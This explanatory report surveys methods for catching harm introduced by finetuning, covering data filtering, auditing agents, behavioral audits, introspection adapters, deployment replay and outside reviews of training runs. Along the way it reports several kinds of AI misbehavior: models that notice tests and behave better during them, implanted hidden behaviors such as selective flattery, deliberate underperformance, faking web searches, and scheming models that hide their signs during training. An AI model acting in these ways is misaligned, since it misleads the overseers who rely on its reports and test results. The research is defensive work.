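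In Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, then rose to 39.0% at 40%. The team did not report results for removing 40% at random, so the smaller dataset may explain part of the reversal. Another possible reason is that the filter also deletes useful safety examples. At 20%, it had already removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tülu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests.

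The method did less well at explaining emergent misalignment. The team tested whether gradients could distinguish insecure code from similar secure code by comparing both with a misaligned model's harmful answers on other subjects. AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. With the original models, from before the insecure-code training, it fell to 0.431 and 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer could therefore have used this signal to investigate the damage only after training, too late to prevent it.

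The signal also depended on which model's answers served as the target. When the misaligned Qwen model scored the code against the Mistral model's harmful answers, AUROC was 0.247, so the secure code usually ranked as more suspicious than the insecure code.

### Weighting parts of a response

Filters usually keep or drop whole rows, but a long response can contain good and bad parts. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proposes giving each part its own weight. A guard model, which is a kind of moderation classifier, reads the response piece by piece and estimates after each piece how safe the response is so far. If s is that estimate, from 0 to 1, the loss for the piece is

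s × (ordinary loss) + (1 − s) × λ × (distance from the original model).

The distance measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from their values before finetuning, and λ sets how strongly training resists that movement. The model learns the piece almost normally when s is 0.95, but when s is 0.05, training mostly keeps those probabilities where they were.

The argument for this approach is that row-level filtering fails badly when the guard misses harmful rows. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, dropping flagged rows gave a safety score of 79.2% when the guard missed 3% of harmful rows, and 56.4% with a different guard that missed 18%. When the responses mixed harmful and harmless content, the first guard missed 34% and the score fell to 14.8%. The paper reports that weighting by piece improved safety by 20.41% over the best earlier defense.

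A related method leaves selected words out of the loss. Bhalla and colleagues found that this worked well for formatting, which appears in identifiable places in a text, but less reliably for traits such as overconfidence, which can run through a whole answer. They restored refusals most consistently by changing the reward instead of the data. A changed reward can train the model against a behavior, whereas deleting examples can only stop them from reinforcing it.

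Weighting by piece has the same limitation as the guard model. If every piece looks safe, s stays near 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary finetuning. A response that recommends keeping raw wildlife recordings would get full weight throughout.

### When there is no small set of bad rows

In the earlier calculation, 1,000 rows each move a behavior by 0.01, for a total of 10. Removing any 200 rows lowers the total to 8, and a developer would have to remove 900 to lower it to 1. Ranking the rows helps only if some contribute more than others, so the fair test is to compare removing the top-ranked rows with removing the same number at random.

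*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* compared removing rows by influence score with removing them at random, for a model finetuned on 5,900 rows of bad career advice, with 12 training runs for each setting. With all rows included, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the rows barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

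The rows differ in influence, but the effect does not depend on a few of them. Training on a random 5% of the rows (295) was enough to reproduce it, and even training on the least influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of about 20%.

The most influential rows also vary from model to model. For car advice, rankings from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. A provider therefore cannot rank a file's rows once and rely on that ranking for every model it hosts.

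All of those rows contained bad advice. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, first tried an easier case, mixing 6,000 rows of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones. Each method removed 6,000 rows before retraining:

| How they chose the rows | Risky rows left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
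| Influence functions | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 163 | 0.0% |

Here the bad rows were a distinct group, and a judge model that simply read the rows was best at finding them. The 163 it missed did no measurable harm among 5,837 ordinary rows. That contrasts with the 295 rows of career advice, which were not mixed with ordinary rows. A filter may not need to catch every bad row if enough good data remains.

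Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to seven behaviors that OLMo 3 7B shows after ordinary finetuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They finetuned the model on about 25,000 rows, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest, and retrained. For every behavior except refusal, targeted removal generally did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the rows paired "valid" with words like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the dataset did not make the model tell users that their feelings are valid any less often.

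A drop in one bad behavior is not enough to show that a filter worked. In one run, using a probe to choose which rows to remove sharply reduced references to ethical theories, but the training had apparently failed, and the model behaved much as it had before finetuning on every other measure too.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviors as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. Finetuning on coding problems alone produced all of them except refusal, though some were weaker. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of the model that had seen less assistant-like text, which fits this explanation.

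Refusal seems to come from identifiable rows. Adding the highest-ranked refusal examples to the coding data brought refusals back.

The experiment was small, using LoRA and 1% of the original dataset, and some of its results are disputed. Removing the markers for bold text from the training data did not reduce bold text in the answers, but a reader of Rosser and Lee's post reported that it did in a quick replication that used different rows. Murray and colleagues also succeeded with a similar edit, deleting "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's data. A habit that comes from one phrase in the finetuning data may be much easier to remove than one the model had before finetuning.

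Deleting most of a dataset sometimes leaves the finetuned model just as capable. *Concept Influence* (Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple probes approximate a slower attribution method and run about 20 times faster. In one test, it reports that Qwen2.5-7B finetuned on only the "safest" 5% of a public collection of conversations was as capable as a model trained on the whole collection and gave fewer harmful answers. But general conversation data probably contains a lot of repetition. A company with 500 examples of its own specialized work could not expect to keep 25 and get the same model.

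Influence scores are only estimates, so a developer has to retrain the model to find out whether removing the examples worked. In Rosser and Lee's project, retraining accounted for most of the time and cost.

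## Does testing the trained model catch what data review misses?

Developers have to test a trained model to find out how it behaves, whatever they filtered out of the dataset. They can ask the model the same questions before and after finetuning. The two versions differ only in the finetuning, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from it.

### Comparing the model before and after

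Testing the model before finetuning matters because models already have faults at that stage. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, gave misaligned answers to about a quarter of the physical-safety questions before the context-confusion finetuning. A developer who tested only the finetuned model could have blamed the dataset for those faults too.

Small changes take many answers to detect. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time before finetuning and 2% after. With n independent answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is

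√[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n].

With 100 answers from each version, the standard error of the increase is 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the increase itself. The developer would need about 1,200 answers from each version for the increase to be twice its standard error.

A test result applies only to the model tested. Another training run on the same data can produce a different result, so the new model needs its own test. Testing still has an advantage over reading the data because it examines the model that people will use.

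### Why a standard benchmark can miss the change

A benchmark usually reports an average over its questions. If Δₖ is the change in misaligned answers in setting k, and wₖ is the share of questions about that setting, the benchmark measures

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + …

Suppose finetuning raises a model's failure rate on questions about privacy at home by 40 percentage points. If five of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about that, the average failure rate rises by only 0.2 points, which looks like noise. If none are, it doesn't change at all. This is how models with context confusion could do well on a general test of misalignment, and how a model that had started to flatter everyone could pass OpenAI's evaluation, which covered 13 categories but not flattery.

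*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes standard evaluations for testing only for what their designers had in mind. It studies an alternative called model diffing, an automatic search for systematic differences between two models. A language model that described the differences in words did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

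Other methods look for changes that do not yet show in the model's answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. Shifts in these probabilities can reveal a new behavior even on unrelated text, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess which question would elicit it.

Finding a difference is easier than deciding whether it is bad, since finetuning is supposed to change the model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a finetuned model with its base model over a list of tasks. This method sometimes flags words that the model picked up from harmless training, and it can miss a problem in a task that isn't on the list. It works only if someone has kept the base model and knows that the finetuned one came from it, which is a good reason to record a model's provenance as well as the data's.

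In some cases, comparing a model's weight changes with those of reference models can distinguish harmful from harmless finetuning very well. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), this method reached an AUROC of 0.995 when 5% of the training data taught compliance with harmful requests. But a moderation classifier has a fair chance of catching such data, and the result does not show that the method would detect harm from examples that are each acceptable on their own.

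### An agent that audits finetuning jobs

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, combined data review with model testing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the finetuning dataset and to the original and finetuned models, and asked it to investigate the finetuning job and rate its risk from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 meant minimal risk, and 9 or 10 meant severe failures.

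The agent could read individual rows, get a summary of the whole dataset, query both models and run Python code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its standard form or adapted to what it found in the data.

The test set had eight harmful finetunes, all based on published attacks, and five benign ones, including one on Alpaca. The team made all 13 through OpenAI's finetuning service, and the harmful ones got past the existing defenses. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in total. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that it caught:

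| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and summary | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
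| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the two models without seeing the data was barely better than guessing. Several of the harmful models looked fairly safe on ordinary questions, and the agent had no way to know what else to ask. Reading the data alone caught 23.1%, and the benchmark alone caught 19.4%. An agent that could use the data to decide what to test did best, at 56.2%. So testing catches what data review misses, but much of its value here depended on reading the data.

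Adding tools did not always improve detection. Adding the summary to the adapted benchmark cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2% at the stricter cutoff but raised it slightly at the looser one. Such a large swing is plausible because there were only 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools. A 1% false positive rate therefore means a single false alarm, and one or two benign models with very high scores can sharply lower the measured detection rate. The 56.2% figure is uncertain for the same reason.

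Some false alarms were arguably correct. The agent gave high scores to benign finetunes with weakened refusals, a change that ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca can cause. Egler and colleagues counted these as errors because nobody had intended harm, but a provider worried about accidental misalignment would want to know about them. However, a persistent auditor can talk even a sound model into a harmful answer, so one such answer doesn't prove that finetuning did damage.

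Repeating the audit helped a lot. An agent that reviewed the reports of ten separate audits and could investigate further caught 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same access to data and questions caught 5.6%. Both figures are for Claude Sonnet 4, which is far behind current models, so a newer auditor might do better.

### What a 1% false positive rate means for a provider

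A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but harmful jobs are probably rare. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 finetuning jobs and one in 1,000 is harmful. The agent would catch about 56 of the 100 harmful jobs. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 999. Only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be harmful:

56 / (56 + 999) ≈ 0.053

The share depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are and on the false positive rate. These figures assume that the agent still catches 56.2% in every case:

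| Harmful jobs | False positive rate | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 56 | 100 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 5,620 | 900 | 86% |

A provider that automatically rejected every flagged job in the first row would turn away about 18 honest customers for each harmful job it stopped, and would still miss 44 harmful jobs. Using the flags to choose jobs for closer review makes more sense, since 1,055 jobs are far easier to examine than 100,000.

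A second audit of the flagged jobs would leave about 32 harmful and 10 harmless ones still flagged if its errors were independent of the first audit's. They probably wouldn't be, because if a harmless dataset really has weakened a model's refusals, the second audit is likely to find that too.

Accidental damage may be much more common than deliberate attacks, which would make warnings about it correct more often. In the study of 138 models finetuned on harmless data, 84 became noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests. At that rate, a warning about weakened refusals would often be right. But Egler and colleagues measured detection on deliberate attacks, and they describe subtle, unintended damage as an unsolved problem for their agent.

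### Behavioral audits

Petri, the tool used to test GPT-4.1 in the forecasting study, starts from a short description of a scenario. A model called the auditor plays the user and invents the setting, including any tools and their results. Anthropic, which developed Petri, says the auditor can roll a conversation back and try another approach.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 scenarios. In its comparison of frontier models, two auditors ran every scenario and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores for each model. Anthropic cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to each other, because the absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios could bring out a given behavior. This limitation matters little when testers run the same scenarios on a model before and after finetuning.

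The auditor and its instructions should also stay the same. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that what an automated auditor brings out can depend on the context it receives, so a change in the auditor could look like a change in the model.

Capable models can also recognize a test and behave better during it. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor to be redone. Together these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But they also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them. A lower score for taking drastic action uninvited therefore did not always mean better behavior.

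Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. An add-on for version 3 runs tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

Broad audits still miss behavior that depends on context. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an investigating agent look for them. One model gave users who worked at Anthropic only enthusiastic feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning often failed to bring out behavior like this but easily exposed general flattery, which appeared in nearly every answer.

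The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary chat alone and more than 50% of the time with a tool that generated varied prompts for it. The agent could make up to ten guesses, and every model had a hidden behavior, so these rates don't measure how often it would report a hidden behavior in a normal model.

The study also helps explain why some tools found accurate evidence on their own but did not improve the investigation. The agent often used a tool only five to ten times, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behavior and mistook it for a normal quirk. A provider should therefore test the whole audit as well as the individual tools.

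### Training a model to describe what it learned

Another approach is to ask the finetuned model what changed. Models answer such questions unreliably, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Introspection Adapters*) trained models to report their changes. They finetuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known behavior, such as always choosing the cheapest home. Then they trained one small set of added weights, the introspection adapter, that made each copy describe its behavior when asked. The adapter can also be attached to new finetunes of the same base model.

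The AuditBench agent identified 59% of hidden behaviors with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The team also tested the adapter on nine finetuned models that reproduced a published attack, where the training data may contain nothing a reviewer could recognize as harmful. A list of five guesses drawn from the model's answers included the harmful behavior in 57.8% of runs, and in at least one run for seven of the nine models.

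These results are impressive for a test that doesn't require anyone to read the dataset, but Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate. The adapter tends to produce descriptions of behaviors from its own training set even when the model being tested doesn't have them. In one test, 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed described such underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't deliberately underperform. If most finetuning jobs are harmless, a provider would spend most of its time checking false positives.

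The method also requires training hundreds of example models first, but applying the finished adapter takes little compute. It therefore suits a provider with many customers on one base model better than a company with a single finetune.

Researchers had deliberately implanted the behaviors in all of those example models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects instead. They collected 213 finetuned models from a public site, scored each one and its base model on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, and used the differences to train an adapter that could describe shifts in models and categories it had not seen in training.

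This is much closer to what an ordinary customer needs. But the benchmark scores measure compliance with harmful requests, so an adapter trained on them is unlikely to mention bad advice about privacy. Yoshida and colleagues present such reports as a low-effort first check before full testing, which seems the right use.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for estimating how often a fault will affect real users, which invented questions can't show. The researchers take past conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the rate of each kind serves as a forecast of its rate after release.

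The team analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehavior later changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For misbehaviors that OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

Estimates of the exact rate were rougher. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It did better mainly where rates had changed. The worst error was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between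 the simulated and real environments, which they think better engineering could reduce.

Replayed conversations are also much harder to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

A company that finetunes a support assistant could likewise replay old customer messages from its logs through the model before and after finetuning. If finetuning had made the assistant careless about privacy, the replay would show how often that affects its answers to real customer questions. The study did not test this on models finetuned by customers, and a company with a new product has no logs. Public conversations are a possible substitute. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset were off by a factor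 of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

Simulated conversations can still miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including at least one (1 − e⁻⁰·¹). Stress tests that search for such failures are still necessary.

### Why a clean test may not survive the next update

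All these tests measure the model as it is now. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no black-box test, one that looks only at inputs and outputs, can guarantee that a model will stay aligned after further training.

A model with two weights shows the idea. It multiplies its input first by w₁ and then by w₂. In version A, both weights are 1. In version B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both versions return every input unchanged, so no black-box test can tell them apart. Now train each for one step to return 2 when the input is 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01:

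| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Version B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

The same training step changed version B's output about 50 times as much. A large model's weights can be arranged in many more ways without changing any output. The proof shows that with some of these arrangements, a single harmless update makes the model produce a forbidden answer, even if the update is unrelated to that answer.

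The team also built language models with this weakness. One version of Llama-3.2-3B responded safely to 95.4% of a set of harmful requests. After one training step on 32 harmless Alpaca rows, it responded safely to 8.5%. The ordinary version of the model barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.3%. When the step used math problems instead, the weakened model still responded safely to 92.3% of the requests, so a trial update with one harmless dataset can't rule out a loss of safety with another.

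Bakman and colleagues created these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme cases. They also did not build their language models exactly as the proof specifies, so a thorough enough test might have distinguished them from normal ones. The result is therefore a stronger warning about models from untrusted sources than about a provider's own.

A safety test of the finished model remains valid as long as nobody trains the model again. A customer who finetunes a base model cannot rely on the base model's safety results, and a developer who adds even a small update needs to repeat the tests.

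### Outside assessment of the training run

Developers could also let outsiders examine how they trained a model, as Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes for the most advanced models. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, is mainly worried about scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It argues that signs of scheming may be visible partway through training and gone by the end, because the model has learned to hide them or the developer has trained them away.

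Apollo asks for access in stages:

| Assessment | What outsiders would examine |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Saved versions of the model from during training, including their written reasoning |
| Data inspections | Finetuning datasets, reinforcement learning tasks, rewards and the model's attempts |
| Process reviews | A record of problems the developer noticed and how it responded |

The process review covers the developer's history of fixes, which can't be seen in the data or the final model. A developer may notice a fault, add examples that suppress it, and repeat this many times. Each fix can be reasonable, but together they may train the model to do well on the developer's checks while the cause of the faults remains. Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this is too much.

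Trade secrets are the biggest practical obstacle. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as details of an algorithm. Outsiders could work with the first kind on the developer's computers, with strict limits on what they can copy. For the second kind, Apollo can offer little beyond confidentiality agreements, because evaluators will remember what they read.

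There is also no established way to recognize scheming in a training run, and outsiders can't develop one without access. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or narrow slices of new ones. A developer could pick two saved versions of a model that are close together in training but behave differently, and share only the data used between them. This would also be a sensible way to study a finetuning dataset, because the evaluator would have the rows and the model from before and after training on them.

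Apollo is less worried about the time this work takes, because it can be done during training without delaying a release. That may be optimistic, since a serious finding near the end of training would presumably delay the release.

Apollo plans to run these assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. It also says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterward. The case for process reviews is less speculative, because developers already add data in response to faults and outsiders have little way of knowing how often they do.
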